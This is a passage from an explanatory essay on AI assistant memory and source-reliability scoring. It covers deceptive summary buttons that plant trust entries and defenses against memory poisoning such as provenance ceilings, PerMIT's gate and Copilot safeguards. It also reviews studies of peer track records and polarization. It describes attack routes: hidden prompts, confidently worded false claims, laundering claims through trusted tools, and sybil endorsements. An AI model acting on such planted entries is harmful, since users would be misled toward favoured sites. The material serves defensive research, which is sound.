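Publishers can also ask for trust openly, as they do with Google's Preferred Sources. The page with O'Flaherty's article on memory poisoning, for example, has a link inviting readers to add the publication as a preferred source. A deceptive summary button creates much the same kind of entry, but without the agreement of the reader, who only wanted a summary.

Microsoft compares the hidden prompts to adware, which also stays with users without their informed consent and repeatedly promotes particular brands. In Search Engine Land's *AI buttons*, the marketing consultant Casey Markee considers hidden instructions deceptive but defends most bloggers' buttons, arguing that they offer a visible, ready-made request that readers can edit or ignore, which is closer to bookmarking a site. Search Engine Journal similarly accepts the word "nudge" only if the site properly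 discloses what a click does.

Disclosure is the right standard, but a visible request may not meet it, because people who want a summary may not read the rest of the request before they send it. One of Markee's examples of good practice asks the assistant to summarize a recipe and to associate the site with expertise in that kind of cooking. That goes further than a bookmark, which shows only that the reader may want to return.

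Readers also seem to use these buttons mostly for practical help. On one food blog that Markee examined, they clicked 5,416 times for ingredient substitutions and 745 times for a summary. A site could offer a separate button for asking an assistant to remember it, and the assistant could ask the user to confirm before it stores anything.

Companies would have less to gain from planting entries if the assistant never raised its estimate of a site's reliability because of a user's request, even a genuine one. They would still benefit from a guaranteed place in the search.

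Search companies have begun to prohibit some kinds of manipulation. According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode*, Google clarified on May 15, 2026, that its existing spam policies apply to AI answers in its search engine. Because these policies cover Google Search, they don't seem to prohibit a company from planting a memory in another developer's assistant.

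### When ratings help a memory system

Rules and confirmation screens won't stop every planted entry, so a memory system also needs a way to weigh conflicting claims. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, studied this with Nous, an experimental system that stores probabilities instead of recording claims as simply true. For example, it might give an 87% probability that someone works for one company and an 8% probability that they work for another.

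When a new report arrives, Nous updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule. If there are *n* possible values and the report has reliability *r*, the odds of the reported value against any one alternative change by the factor

$$\frac{r\,(n-1)}{1-r}$$

When a question has only two possible answers, a report with a reliability of 0.9 multiplies the odds of the reported answer by nine. A report with a reliability of 0.5 has no effect, and one with a reliability of 0.2 divides the odds by four.

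Singh found that the Bayesian update was about as accurate as keeping the newest value on questions about ordinary conversations. Those conversations seldom contained claims that contradicted each other and differed in reliability, and Nous gave every report the same rating. In a simulation with contradictory reports and equal ratings, the Bayesian update scored 67, while keeping the newest value scored 74. The update scored 100 when Singh supplied ratings that matched the reports' actual reliability.

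An assistant rarely knows those ratings, so Singh had a model estimate them from the wording. Confident-sounding statements received an average of 0.95, and hedged ones received 0.23. With these estimates, Nous scored 100 in scenarios where someone's circumstances changed and some statements about them were false, compared with 67 for keeping the newest value and 90 for a model that read all the original statements.

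But Singh had written most of the scenarios so that the confident statements were true. In a separate set where the true statements sounded hesitant and the false ones sounded certain, Nous got every scenario wrong, while keeping the newest value got 42% right. Confidence may be a useful clue in everyday conversation, but a company that wants an assistant's trust has an incentive to sound confident.

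### Using the channel as a ceiling

Singh tested this weakness by writing false statements in an authoritative style. The model gave them an average reliability of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for hedged versions. Because Singh both wrote the statements and designed the rater, the result doesn't show how often a real attacker would succeed. It does show why trust can't be based mainly on wording, which the attacker controls.

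An attacker usually has less control over the channel through which a claim arrives. Singh therefore gave each channel a rating and took the lower of that rating and the one based on content:

$$r = \min(r_{\text{channel}},\, r_{\text{content}})$$

This is a *provenance ceiling*. Hesitant wording can lower a claim's rating, but confident wording can't raise it above the limit for its channel.

Suppose the user says in four messages, each rated 0.6, that the health site is unreliable. If the odds start even, the probability that the site is reliable falls to 16%. A web page then confidently says the site is reliable. If the page is rated 0.96, it raises the probability from 16% to 83%. If ratings for web pages are capped at 0.2, it lowers the probability from 16% to 5%.

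In Singh's main security test, four trusted reports first established a true value. An attacker then sent up to 50 false reports through a channel with a rating of 0.2. Keeping the newest value and rating reports by their wording both failed after one false report. Going with the majority withstood three false reports but failed against ten. With 50, all three methods failed every time, while the provenance ceiling kept the attacker's success rate at 0%.

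When Singh gave false reports the same trust as true ones, the attack succeeded every time, so the protection came from the ratings and not from the Bayesian arithmetic. The defense held for channels rated at 0.5 or below, however many reports the attacker sent, but failed for channels rated above about 0.55.

That limit fits a question with two possible answers, where a report trusted at 0.5 has no effect. Above 0.5, each false report moves the estimate slightly in the attacker's favor, so enough of them will succeed. With five possible answers, by Singh's formula, a report has no effect at 0.2. A ceiling of 0.3 would then let an attacker win through repetition, even though 0.3 sounds low. A designer would need to adjust the ceiling for the number of possible answers, or count repeated claims from one origin only once.

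### True corrections and borrowed trust

The ceiling also blocks true information. When Singh sent correct reports through a channel rated at 0.3, average accuracy in the contradiction tests fell from 100% to 54%. It fell to 21% in the scenarios with the most false reports, but only to 88% in those with few conflicts.

Suppose a small blog correctly reports that the health site has a new owner. If the assistant rates the blog 0.3 and there are two possible answers, it would treat the post as evidence that the site had *not* changed hands. A rating of 0.5 would avoid this, but the assistant would still learn nothing from the post. It would do better to treat the post as a reason to check a stronger source, such as the publisher's own announcement or a company register.

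An attacker can also get around the ceiling by passing a false claim through a tool that the system trusts. For example, a trusted summarizing tool might read a web page and repeat its claims. In Singh's simulation, the attack always succeeded when the summary received the tool's high rating, and never succeeded when it received the original page's low rating. Singh described how to trace claims to their origin in this way but didn't build a system that does it, and considers the tracing the hard part of the defense.

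The 0% result has other limitations. Singh assigned the correct rating to each channel instead of having the system work it out. The tests used simulated reports and a minimal coding assistant, not a commercial product. They show that a provenance ceiling can work if the ratings are right, but not that a company can correctly rate millions of websites and tools.

In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck (2026) noted that an untrusted origin can disappear when an agent summarizes a page in its own words, when a trusted tool repeats the page, or when several planted items appear to confirm each other. Louck's design records where information came from as soon as it enters memory. Anything derived from untrusted information, including the agent's own notes, remains untrusted.

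One defense lets an untrusted note influence a consequential action, such as a payment, only if two independent trusted parties confirm the relevant detail or the user approves that specific action. Copies of the same claim don't count as separate confirmations. In tests on eight models, attacks that disguised the origin of a claim succeeded up to 68% of the time against other defenses, but never against this one.

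The guarantee applies to actions, but a planted trust entry does most of its damage by biasing answers, which Louck leaves out of scope. The design lets an assistant use an untrusted note in an answer as long as it shows where the note came from. It might therefore stop the planted line from sending the user's money to the health site, but not from changing the assistant's answer about migraines.

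A stricter version could require independent confirmation before any entry increased the assistant's trust in a site. For the health site, that might mean two independent sets of checks against official drug labels. Reliable local sources that few people have checked would have trouble meeting this standard.

These designs also depend on labeling the channel correctly, which is difficult with the summary buttons because their hidden requests reach the assistant in the same place as a user's own questions. If the system labels everything that arrives there as the user's words, a company's prompt gets the highest level of trust. The software would have to distinguish what a user typed from text that a link supplied, and ask before storing anything from the link.

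### Safeguards in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In June 2026, Microsoft described how its workplace assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, protects its memory. Before the system stores anything, classifiers scan for malicious instructions and remove any they find. When the assistant uses its memory tool to save something, a second check, called Task Adherence, tests whether that action matches what the user intended.

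Copilot also records memory updates in an organization's audit log, so security staff can investigate unexpected changes. Administrators can set policies for personalization, and users can review and delete memories. Microsoft says it eventually wants the log to trace a memory fully, from the original content to the answers it influenced.

Microsoft's design principles fit the research well. Microsoft recommends that before storing information, a system should establish the user's intent and the information's origin, and that before using it, the system should check it again for age and tampering. It also recommends that ordinary software enforce limits on access to memory, because instructions to a model are not a reliable security boundary.

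The account gives no success rates, so it is hard to tell how much protection these measures provide. Task Adherence could catch a deceptive button if it treats only the summary as what the user wanted, but it may help less if it treats the entire prewritten request that way. The audit log is much more useful to a company with security staff than to someone using an assistant at home.

### PerMIT's confirmation gate

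Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PerMIT*, propose a stronger separation. PerMIT trusts only what the user types and what someone confirms at a gate. It uses two models:

1. A reader model searches the untrusted memory. It can read web pages and emails stored there, but it has no tools with which to act.
2. The main model plans the task and uses tools, but it doesn't see the untrusted text. It receives a placeholder that stands for whatever the reader found.
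3. If the main model needs the actual text, the gate displays the exact content, its source and the user's original instruction. The user, a model or both can then approve or reject it.

Jiang and colleagues proved two guarantees and verified them for a single user in the proof-checking language Lean. Under one of them, *Action Integrity*, everything the agent passes to a sensitive tool, such as one that sends email, must be either something the user typed or the exact value that someone approved for that tool.

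The other guarantee, *Reasoning Integrity*, concerns the main model's behavior. Suppose two runs have the same starting conditions, user input and random choices, but different text hidden in untrusted memory. If the gate displays the same things and receives the same decisions in both, the main model behaves identically. Hidden text can therefore affect the model only through something that appears at the gate.

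In the health site example, this means a planted line saved from a web page couldn't silently change the answer, because the main model wouldn't read the line unless someone had approved it. This protects against biased answers much better than simply showing the model a warning.

The guarantees assume that the system labels sources correctly, displays content faithfully and never changes stored items, and that approval is valid. If a user absentmindedly confirms "trusted health site", PerMIT treats the site as trusted. Jiang and colleagues say that trust in their system "denotes provenance and authorization, not factual correctness".

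An approval can also cover more than the user expects. Once someone has approved an exact value for a tool, the agent can use it with that tool again without asking, even for a different purpose. If a user approves the health site's name for a search about recipes, the agent could later use it in a search about migraines. Also limiting approvals by subject and time would make this less likely.

Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT with four main models on attacks that used planted memories to steal private data. No attacks succeeded when a model checked requests at the gate. When the gate accepted every request, attacks succeeded 0% of the time with two of the main models and 10% with the other two. Most of the protection in these tests therefore came from the separation itself rather than the gate's decisions. However, the benchmark has only about twenty attacks for each setup, and it doesn't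 test whether an assistant favors a website.

The gate also blocks harmless requests. The models that served as gatekeepers rejected between 8% and 32% of them, depending on the combination of models. In the worst case, a measure of the agent's usefulness fell to 50%, compared with 90% when the gatekeeper's decisions were perfect. Human gatekeepers might make fewer mistakes, but they could also start approving everything if the gate interrupts them too often.

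To reduce these interruptions, PerMIT can share approvals between users. In the researchers' main example, an item needs ten endorsements before others can use it without confirming it themselves. If someone objects, 20 members of a 31-user panel must accept the item. If honest reviewers catch a planted item 60% of the time and an attacker controls only two identities, the item has at most a 0.9% chance of getting through per attempt.

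An attacker with ten accounts could supply all ten endorsements, and the calculation would then offer no useful protection. Honest reviewers may also make the same mistakes as each other, especially if they are copies of one model. In a live test, none of 12 planted items reached the approved level, but the researchers have not yet tested attackers who keep adapting their text to fool live reviewers.

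Ten honest endorsements wouldn't make the health site accurate either, so a shared trust entry would still need to record what the endorsers checked.

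## Whether remembered reliability makes answers more accurate

Keeping attackers out of a track record is worthwhile only if the record leads to better answers. An assistant could remember which sources had been right, consult the best one first and still give the wrong answer. Feng, Yang and Poria (2026) found in *Σ-Mem* that remembering who had been right often made answers more accurate. In contrast, Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026) found in *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain* that it led agents to better-informed sources but had no clear effect on accuracy.

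In both studies, the sources were other AI models, called peers, rather than websites, and the researchers graded answers against known correct ones. A user's assistant seldom gets such clear feedback about a website, so the conditions for relying on a track record were better in these studies than they would usually be in practice.

### How Σ-Mem keeps its record

In Σ-Mem, a central model chooses among answers from several peers. The system keeps a separate record for each peer that depends on the type of question. The type of question mattered for the three small models that served as peers. One got 81% of the training questions in mathematics right but only 13% of those that required finding an answer in a passage. Another got 62% of the mathematics questions and 84% of the passage questions right.

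Σ-Mem represents each question as a direction φ, a list of numbers arranged so that similar questions point in similar directions. Each peer's record is a square table of numbers, *M*. When the correct answer becomes known, the record changes by this rule:

$$M_{\text{new}} = \gamma\,M_{\text{old}} + \eta\,c\,\phi\phi^{\top}$$

Here *c* is +1 if the peer was right and −1 if it was wrong, and η sets how much one answer counts. The decay factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks everything already in the record. The term φφᵀ makes the answer count mostly toward similar questions. One right answer adds η to the peer's score on questions of exactly the same kind, 0.64η on questions with a similarity of 0.8, and nothing on unrelated questions.

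Suppose η is 0.1, γ is 0.9 and all the questions are of one kind. Ten right answers in a row raise a peer's score from 0 to 0.65, and a wrong answer then lowers it to 0.49. The score can never go above 1.

The decay factor γ also determines how quickly a source's score responds when its reliability changes. If a peer with a long perfect record starts getting everything wrong, its score becomes negative after seven errors when γ is 0.9, but only after 69 when γ is 0.99. But slower decay averages out more of the luck in individual answers, so to choose γ, a designer has to guess how suddenly sources go bad.

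Σ-Mem also records which peers tend to fail together, since agreement between two peers with the same weaknesses is poor evidence. It compares each peer with the group's average on the same question. If two of three peers are wrong, the link between those two gets stronger. But if all three are wrong, they all match the average, so Σ-Mem records nothing about mistakes that every peer shares. Even so, including these links improved accuracy in most of the main tests, by up to three percentage points.

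For each new question, the central model judges whether to trust each peer's answer, while Σ-Mem adjusts the model's internal calculations based on that peer's record. The system then returns the chosen peer's answer unchanged.

### When the reliable peer changes

Feng and colleagues tested what happens when the best peer is no longer the best. They took questions that the usual best peer had answered correctly and another peer wrongly, and swapped the two answers in 0%, 50%, 70% or 90% of them. The swaps ran through the whole test, so the peers' reliability changed between training and testing.

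The table shows accuracy on 2,685 questions for the smallest and largest central models. The last column shows the accuracy of a simple Beta-Bernoulli count with decay, which keeps one score per peer across all subjects and ignores the content of the peers' responses.

| Answers swapped | Smallest model, no memory | Smallest model, Σ-Mem | Largest model, no memory | Largest model, Σ-Mem | Simple count |
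|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61.0% | 63.9% | 66.5% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| 50% | 52.9% | 56.4% | 68.9% | 66.0% | 58.2% |
| 70% | 50.5% | 62.7% | 69.7% | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| 90% | 46.2% | 71.1% | 71.0% | 77.0% | 75.2% |

The most impressive result is the smallest model's rise from 46.2% to 71.1%. Without memory, it chose one peer's answer 1,830 times, although the swaps had made that peer the least accurate of the three. With Σ-Mem, it chose that peer's answer 81 times.

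But this pattern was also easy to learn. After the 90% swap, one peer was right on 75.8% of all questions, so always choosing that peer would have beaten the smallest model with Σ-Mem, as the simple count did. Keeping records by subject helped much more when there were no swaps and each peer had its own strengths. The simple count then scored only 51.4%, well below every model with Σ-Mem.

Results were less favorable in the 50% swap, where memory lowered accuracy for four of the five central models. Feng and colleagues reasonably argue that the memory accurately reflected an ambiguous history. But a website that has become unreliable about half the time would leave a similar history, so a capable assistant might do better by judging the current page than by consulting the record.

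### Questions on new subjects

The researchers also tested Σ-Mem on six sets of questions outside the training subjects, including science, common sense and difficult reasoning. They ran each set with five central models, and Σ-Mem improved accuracy in 27 of the 30 cases. The memory kept learning from correct answers during these tests, so the gains don't come only from what it had learned earlier.

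Those gains are relative to the central model's own choice among the answers. A majority vote of the three peers, which uses no memory, beat Σ-Mem in 19 of the 30 cases. Across all the questions, Σ-Mem scored between 59.9% and 61.3%, depending on the central model, and voting scored 59.1%. Σ-Mem's lead came entirely from the difficult reasoning questions, where one peer got 29% right and the other two got 11% and 13%. A vote does badly when one source is much more accurate than the others, and a track record can identify that source.

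When the system chose a peer using only that peer's record, without reading any answers, it scored 60.7% overall, about the same as when the central model also judged the answers. This is encouraging for web search, where an assistant has to decide which pages to open before reading them.

Feng and colleagues also varied the share of questions for which they revealed the correct answer, from 5% to 100%, and the two models they tested were more accurate when that share was higher. Old evidence decayed even after questions without this feedback. An assistant that can check only a few of a site's claims would therefore have a weaker record of the site's reliability, and with this design that record would also decay between checks.

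### Whom to ask in PeerMem

PeerMem tests a more complicated process, in which an agent consults a source and then writes its own answer. Chu and colleagues used six agents, all copies of one model, and questions that require combining facts from two passages. The same two agents received the useful passages for every question, while the other four received irrelevant ones. Nobody told the agents that this assignment was fixed.

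Each agent first answered from its own passage. It then had three chances to choose an agent (possibly itself), read that agent's latest answer and revise its own. It saw only the other agent's short answer, not the passage or reasoning behind it.

A program from *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) chose which peers to consult. The paper reports that models choose badly on their own. In one test, GPT-5 could see how often each peer had been right, yet it consulted the same much weaker model in 294 of 297 interactions. The program predicts how useful each peer will be and adds a bonus for peers it knows less about, so it keeps trying alternatives.

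Chu and colleagues let the program learn on 40 questions, then compared three ways of starting on 40 new ones:

- A *cold start* began with an empty record.
- A *warm start* began with the saved record.
- A *shuffled start* began with the saved record, but with most entries attached to the wrong agents.

All three continued to learn during the new questions. The shuffled start was used to test whether the benefit comes from knowing which agent is which, but the shuffle was incomplete. By chance or design, about a third of the entries about agents with useful passages still pointed to such agents.

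The researchers ran the experiment 12 times each with Qwen3-32B and Gemma-4-31B. Compared with a cold start, a warm start raised the share of consultations in which the other agent held useful evidence by 4.88 percentage points for Qwen and 4.09 for Gemma. The 95% intervals were 0.77 to 9.00 and 1.80 to 6.37, both above zero, so memory probably improved the models' choices of which agents to consult.

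The effect on answers was much less clear. The main measure was token F1, which scores the word overlap between an answer and the correct one. For example, "Indianapolis Speedway" scores 80 out of 100 if the correct answer is "Indianapolis Motor Speedway". A warm start changed the final score by −1.26 points for Qwen (interval −3.15 to +0.62) and by +0.23 points for Gemma (interval −0.57 to +1.04). Both intervals include zero. The differences between the warm and shuffled starts were also too uncertain to show a benefit.

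### From a better source to a better answer

Few consultations shifted to better-informed agents, so even a real benefit would have been hard to see. In the cold-start runs, Qwen agents gained about five more points from reading an agent with useful evidence than from reading one without it. If the gains add up, a shift of about 5% across each agent's three consultations per question should raise the final score by about three-quarters of a point. The same calculation for Gemma gives less than half a point, which is well within Gemma's interval.

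The upper end of Qwen's interval is just below the expected gain, so Qwen agents may also have lost some of the gain after the consultation. They read an answer better than their own in 20.9% of consultations after a warm start, compared with 18.7% after a cold start. But when the two answers differed, they adopted the other agent's answer 25.6% of the time after a warm start and 27.4% after a cold start, a difference that could be due to chance. After either kind of start, they kept their own answer or wrote a third one in about three-quarters of disagreements.

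Readers also sometimes adopted a worse answer. In one case, an agent with the useful passage correctly answered that a company's headquarters were in Mumbai, then changed its answer to "Unknown" after reading that answer from an agent with an irrelevant passage. After a warm start, Qwen agents with a perfect answer replaced it with a worse one in 11.6% of consultations with another agent.

An assistant could fail in the same way with websites. It might open an accurate medical page because the site has been reliable before, then misread it or give more weight to a confidently worded page that says the opposite. Storing more about the site's past reliability would not fix either mistake. Letting the assistant see the evidence behind a source's answer might help more, but PeerMem didn't test that.

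### When the evidence moves

A saved record can also favor a source that is no longer reliable. Chu and colleagues tested this with a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B. After the first 40 questions, they gave the useful passages to two agents that had previously held irrelevant ones, so the saved record then favored the wrong agents.

The planned comparison tested whether moving the evidence changed the effect of a warm start. The estimate was −1.38 points, with an interval from −3.50 to +0.73, so the answer is uncertain. In the runs where the evidence had moved, a warm start lowered the final score by 1.50 points (interval for the change: −2.79 to −0.20). When the evidence stayed in place, the difference was −0.11 points. The 1.50-point loss suggests that outdated memory can do harm, but it was one of many exploratory comparisons, some of which will look significant by chance.

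After the change, agents with a warm start chose themselves five percentage points more often than those with a cold start, but they didn't consult their old favorites more often. This could be especially harmful to an agent that had learned to rely on itself while it held a useful passage and then lost the passage. The design makes it hard to tell whether it was, because moving the evidence changed what the agents themselves knew as well as what their peers knew.

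In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) had models read five earlier rounds of peers' answers and write a profile of each peer before seeing the new question. This separation was needed because small models given everything at once mostly ignored the history. When the researchers reversed which peer was right, those models lost little accuracy, since they had been judging the new answers without relying on the history.

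The profiles helped when peers were deceptive. In a test where one peer was always right and three gave plausible wrong answers, they raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 87.8% to 98.9%. But its accuracy fell by more than 40% when the researchers reversed the peers' reliability. An assistant that relies more on a good record can lose more accuracy when the record is out of date. A complete reversal is an extreme case, though, and the main tests had only 90 and 40 questions.

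When the peers were honest, Gemini 3 Flash did no better with their help than alone, scoring 85.6% both ways on the larger test. Zhou and colleagues suggest this was because the best peer was also Gemini 3 Flash. Even a highly reliable source can add nothing if the assistant already has the same information.

### Why the two results differ

Σ-Mem had much better feedback than PeerMem. It learned from 2,963 training questions, each with a grade for every peer, including those the central model hadn't chosen. In PeerMem, each agent made 120 choices, about 20 per candidate, before the second set of questions, and learned only about the agents it chose.

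PeerMem's feedback was also less direct, because it graded the reader's revised answer instead of the peer's. The reward was half the sum of the reader's new score and its improvement. If a reader already had a perfect answer and ignored a peer's nonsense, the nonsense would still receive a reward of 0.5 out of 1. The record could therefore credit a peer for what the reader already knew.

The two systems also used the chosen source differently. Σ-Mem returned the peer's answer, so choosing a better peer directly improved the result. PeerMem's readers could ignore a good answer or replace their own with a bad one. An ordinary assistant is more like PeerMem here, since it usually combines several pages in its own words.

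Memory also had more room to help in Σ-Mem. After the 90% swap, the smallest model was right 46% of the time, while one peer was right 76%. Σ-Mem also compared memory with no memory, whereas PeerMem compared a saved record with a new one that improved as the agents worked. By the second half of PeerMem's test, Gemma's cold-start agents had nearly caught up, and the warm start's advantage in choosing agents with useful evidence had fallen from 9.6 points to 2.2.

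Learning about sources still appeared to help in PeerMem. Qwen agents that started with no record of their sources finished with an average score of 34.9, compared with 31.6 for agents that chose at random throughout. For Gemma, the scores were 14.9 and 13.8. Choi and colleagues also found that records from earlier questions beat random choice on later ones, even when the program stopped learning, but they didn't compare those records with a fresh start. It's still unclear how much an assistant gains by saving its record when it could quickly build a new one. The gain should be larger for a source it consults only a few times a year, because it would never collect enough evidence about that source in one conversation.

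### Tests on documents

*A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (Lu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest test to an assistant choosing among websites. The researchers divided Wikipedia documents among six simulated sources and corrupted between 0% and 100% of the material in each. The sources behind an answer gained points in proportion to how much their text had contributed if the answer was correct, and lost points if it was wrong. The system used these scores to decide which documents the model read.

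When all six sources covered the same topics, the scores made answers much more accurate. After 500 practice questions, a small Llama model's accuracy was 42.7% or 49.9%, depending on how the system measured each document's contribution. An ordinary system's accuracy was 30.6%. The higher figure exceeds the 44.2% that the ordinary system scored with clean documents, so avoiding bad sources may not explain the whole gain. The most reliable source's share of the documents used rose from about 40% to over 80%.

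When each source held different documents, the gain almost disappeared. Accuracy rose only from 28.7% to 30.6% at best, because the most reliable source often didn't have the document that answered the question. The real web is more like this second case. A site with a perfect record on drug doses may have no page on the migraine supplement, and an assistant that favors it anyway could miss the one site that describes the relevant trial.

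Lu and colleagues also varied the weight given to reliability scores relative to relevance. Accuracy was highest when the scores had about half the weight, and it fell to about 34% when they replaced relevance entirely. An assistant should therefore use a source's track record only to choose among pages that address the question.

Other tests have similar limits. Hwang and colleagues measured answer accuracy only with simulated sources, and Zhao and Welsch's stock-prediction system replayed old news. In Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's test on health documents, the ratings made the results worse for some questions, and the researchers left feedback from real users to future work.

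No study appears to have followed an assistant's record of websites' reliability through months of ordinary use. A useful study could have an assistant check sites' drug doses against official labels for six months, then answer new medical questions with its record intact, erased, or shuffled so that ratings are assigned to the wrong sites. Some of the sites should have changed owners in the meantime, and some questions should be answerable only from an unfamiliar site. The researchers would need to grade the answers as well as the choice of sites.

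## How a record of trust can confirm the user's own errors

An assistant can check a site's dose figures against an official drug label, but most questions have no such independent reference. If the assistant keeps scoring sources anyway, the easiest substitute is to check whether a source agrees with the user's existing beliefs or the model's own answers. A record of "seven right, none wrong" would then show only that the source had agreed with the user or the model seven times.

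*How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) compares two ways of estimating a source's reliability. *Outcome-based* updating checks what a source said against what turned out to be true, while *expectation-based* updating checks it against what the learner currently believes, which may be false.

### One report, two verdicts

Suppose half of all health sites are good (right 90% of the time) and half are worthless (right 50% of the time). A user is 90% sure that the supplement prevents migraines, and a site the user has never seen says it does.

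A good site would say this 82% of the time, by the user's reckoning. It would do so if the claim is true and the site is right (0.9 × 0.9) or if the claim is false and the site is wrong (0.1 × 0.1). A worthless site would say it half the time. The chance that the site is good therefore rises from 50% to 62%:

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{agrees}) = \frac{0.82}{0.82 + 0.50} \approx 0.62$$

If the site instead says that the supplement doesn't work, the chance that it is good falls to 26%:

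$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{disagrees}) = \frac{0.18}{0.18 + 0.50} \approx 0.26$$

A second user, who is 90% sure that the supplement does nothing, draws the opposite conclusion from the same report, even though both users apply Bayes' rule correctly.

Now suppose the supplement does nothing and the site says so. The report lowers the first user's belief in the supplement from 90% to 79%, and the second user's from 10% to 5%. Both have moved toward the truth, but the first now thinks the site is probably worthless and the second thinks it is probably good. If their assistants store only the scores, the first user's assistant will remember an accurate site as a bad one.

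### How the error reaches new subjects

The stored score then affects questions on which the user has no opinion. Suppose both users later ask whether two drugs interact, and both assistants start at 50%. The same site says the drugs do interact. The second user's assistant raises the probability to 75%, but the first user's raises it to only 61% because of an old disagreement about migraines.

Several disagreements make this much worse. Suppose the first user follows a mistaken theory of nutrition and is 90% sure of three separate claims, all of them false. One site contradicts all three, and another affirms all three. The table shows the chance that each site is good under the two ways of keeping score.

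| Site | Scored by agreement with the user | Scored against the correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right all three times | 4% | 85% |
| Wrong all three times | 82% | 1% |

On the question about the drugs, a report from the accurate site would now raise the first user's assistant's estimate from 50% to only 52%, while the same report from the flattering site would raise it to 83%.

If someone is right to be 90% sure of each of three claims, and the errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a thousand. But a person's errors about nutrition may well come from a single book or friend, which makes being wrong about all three more likely.

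The same thing can happen when the assistant judges sources by what the model learned in training. If regulators withdrew a drug after that training ended, an assistant that relied on it would lower its trust in the first site to report the withdrawal. It could make this mistake for every user who asked about the drug.

### Simulations without an answer key

Judging sources by agreement might still work on average, if people are right often enough. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) describes how the 2018 study tested this. A simulated agent received ten reports from one source on whether a single claim was true. Some agents adjusted their trust after each report based on how well it fit their current belief, while others always assumed that the source was right 66% of the time. The researchers varied the source's actual reliability from 0% to 100% and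 ran each combination of settings 1,000 times.

When the agents started with no opinion about the claim, adjusting trust made little difference to the accuracy of their beliefs. With very reliable sources, the agents that adjusted their trust did slightly worse, according to von Sydow and colleagues. Neither the agents that adjusted their trust nor those that didn't could detect a consistent liar. An agent that starts out mildly trusting a liar comes to believe the lies, and the liar's later reports seem to confirm that it is reliable.

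These agents considered only one claim, whereas an assistant could compare a source with a user's beliefs on many subjects. The assistant would have more evidence for judging the source, but a mistaken user could also mislead it in more ways.

In *Knowledge through social networks* (2024), Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow simulated groups of 30, 60 or 90 agents judging whether a claim was true. Each agent occasionally received evidence about the claim, and in some runs agents also told their neighbors what they believed. The researchers counted a group as polarized if, after 50 rounds, at least one agent was more than 99.9% sure the claim was true and at least one was more than 99.9% sure it was false.

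Private memories most resemble the runs without communication, since each assistant learns about sources separately. In those runs, groups with fixed trust never polarized, but groups that adjusted their trust sometimes did. Communication increased polarization, especially in bigger networks. The agents had no feelings or loyalties, so polarization can happen without anyone defending a favorite belief.

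Von Sydow and colleagues found that when evidence was right 66% of the time, communicating agents who adjusted their trust had the most accurate average beliefs after about 20 rounds. Communicating agents with fixed trust later overtook them, because some of the groups that adjusted their trust had split into opposing camps and stayed split. A short trial of an assistant could therefore make this kind of trust scoring look better than it is.

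### How the same evidence can drive people apart

In the migraine example, the worst kind of site is only as accurate as a coin toss, so the user might ignore its reports but would never treat them as evidence for the opposite. If the user thinks a site could be wrong more often than right, they might start to do so.

In *Why Bayesian Agents Polarize*, Olsson (2020) gives the example of Mary, who thinks a claim is 75% likely to be true, and John, who thinks it is 25% likely. Both expect a source to be about as accurate as a coin toss, but they allow that it could be somewhat better or worse. When the source first says the claim is true, their beliefs about the claim don't change, but Mary trusts the source more and John trusts it less. When the source repeats itself, Mary becomes surer that the claim is true. John now suspects that the source is usually wrong, so he becomes surer that the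 claim is false. In a 20-round simulation with these starting beliefs, Mary and John ended up almost certain of opposite answers.

People sometimes react as John does. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which participants believed a claim more after a reliable source made it and less after an unreliable source did.

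Beliefs can polarize even when trust in a source stays fixed. Henderson and Gebharter, in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, argue that different initial views of a source's reliability can be enough. Olsson notes that agents in his type of model still polarize, though more slowly, when researchers turn off trust updating. A stored "do not trust this site" entry could therefore push two users apart even if neither assistant ever revised it.

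Telling the truth may not help a source that people already distrust. *A Bayesian Simulation Model of Group Deliberation and Polarization* (Olsson, 2013) found that agents in simulated debates polarized when they told each other the truth but distrusted each other, and also when they trusted each other but gave false reports.

Olsson argues that polarization can be rational, because it can follow from Bayes' rule, and that it can even bring a group closer to the truth on average. In one of his cases, John starts out 10% confident in a true claim and Mary 75%. They end up near 0% and 100%, so their average confidence rises from 42.5% to 50%. But if accuracy is measured by squared error, as in the 2018 simulations, the pair's average error also rises, from 0.44 to 0.50. And John, who began by doubting a true claim, ends up almost certain that it is false.

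### Bubbles and echo chambers

In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes two ways in which people can lose touch with other views. In an *epistemic bubble*, relevant voices are missing, perhaps by accident. Someone who gets news from friends who all teach aesthetics might hear about every new opera but miss important political events. In an *echo chamber*, people have learned in advance to distrust outsiders. They may hear other views often, but they consider the people who hold them dishonest or incompetent.

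The difference matters because showing people more sources can burst a bubble but may reinforce an echo chamber. Suppose a user is 90% sure that the supplement works and then reads five independent sites that say it doesn't. The result depends on how reliable the user thinks those sites are:

| How often the user thinks each site is right | Belief in the supplement after five denials |
|---|---|
| 70%, as for an unknown site | 12% |
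| 52%, as for a site that contradicted the user three times before | 86% |
| 40%, as for a site the user considers biased toward falsehood | 99% |

In the first case, the user was in a bubble, and five new sites were enough to change their mind. In the second, it would take 31 denials just to bring the user down to even odds. In the third, every denial makes the user more confident, so adding sources makes the problem worse.

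An assistant that scores sources on agreement could turn a bubble into something like one of Nguyen's echo chambers, though those are communities and an assistant with one user isn't. A user might become confident of a claim because the assistant happened to show only sites that supported it. When a site with a different view appeared, the assistant would lower its score for disagreeing.

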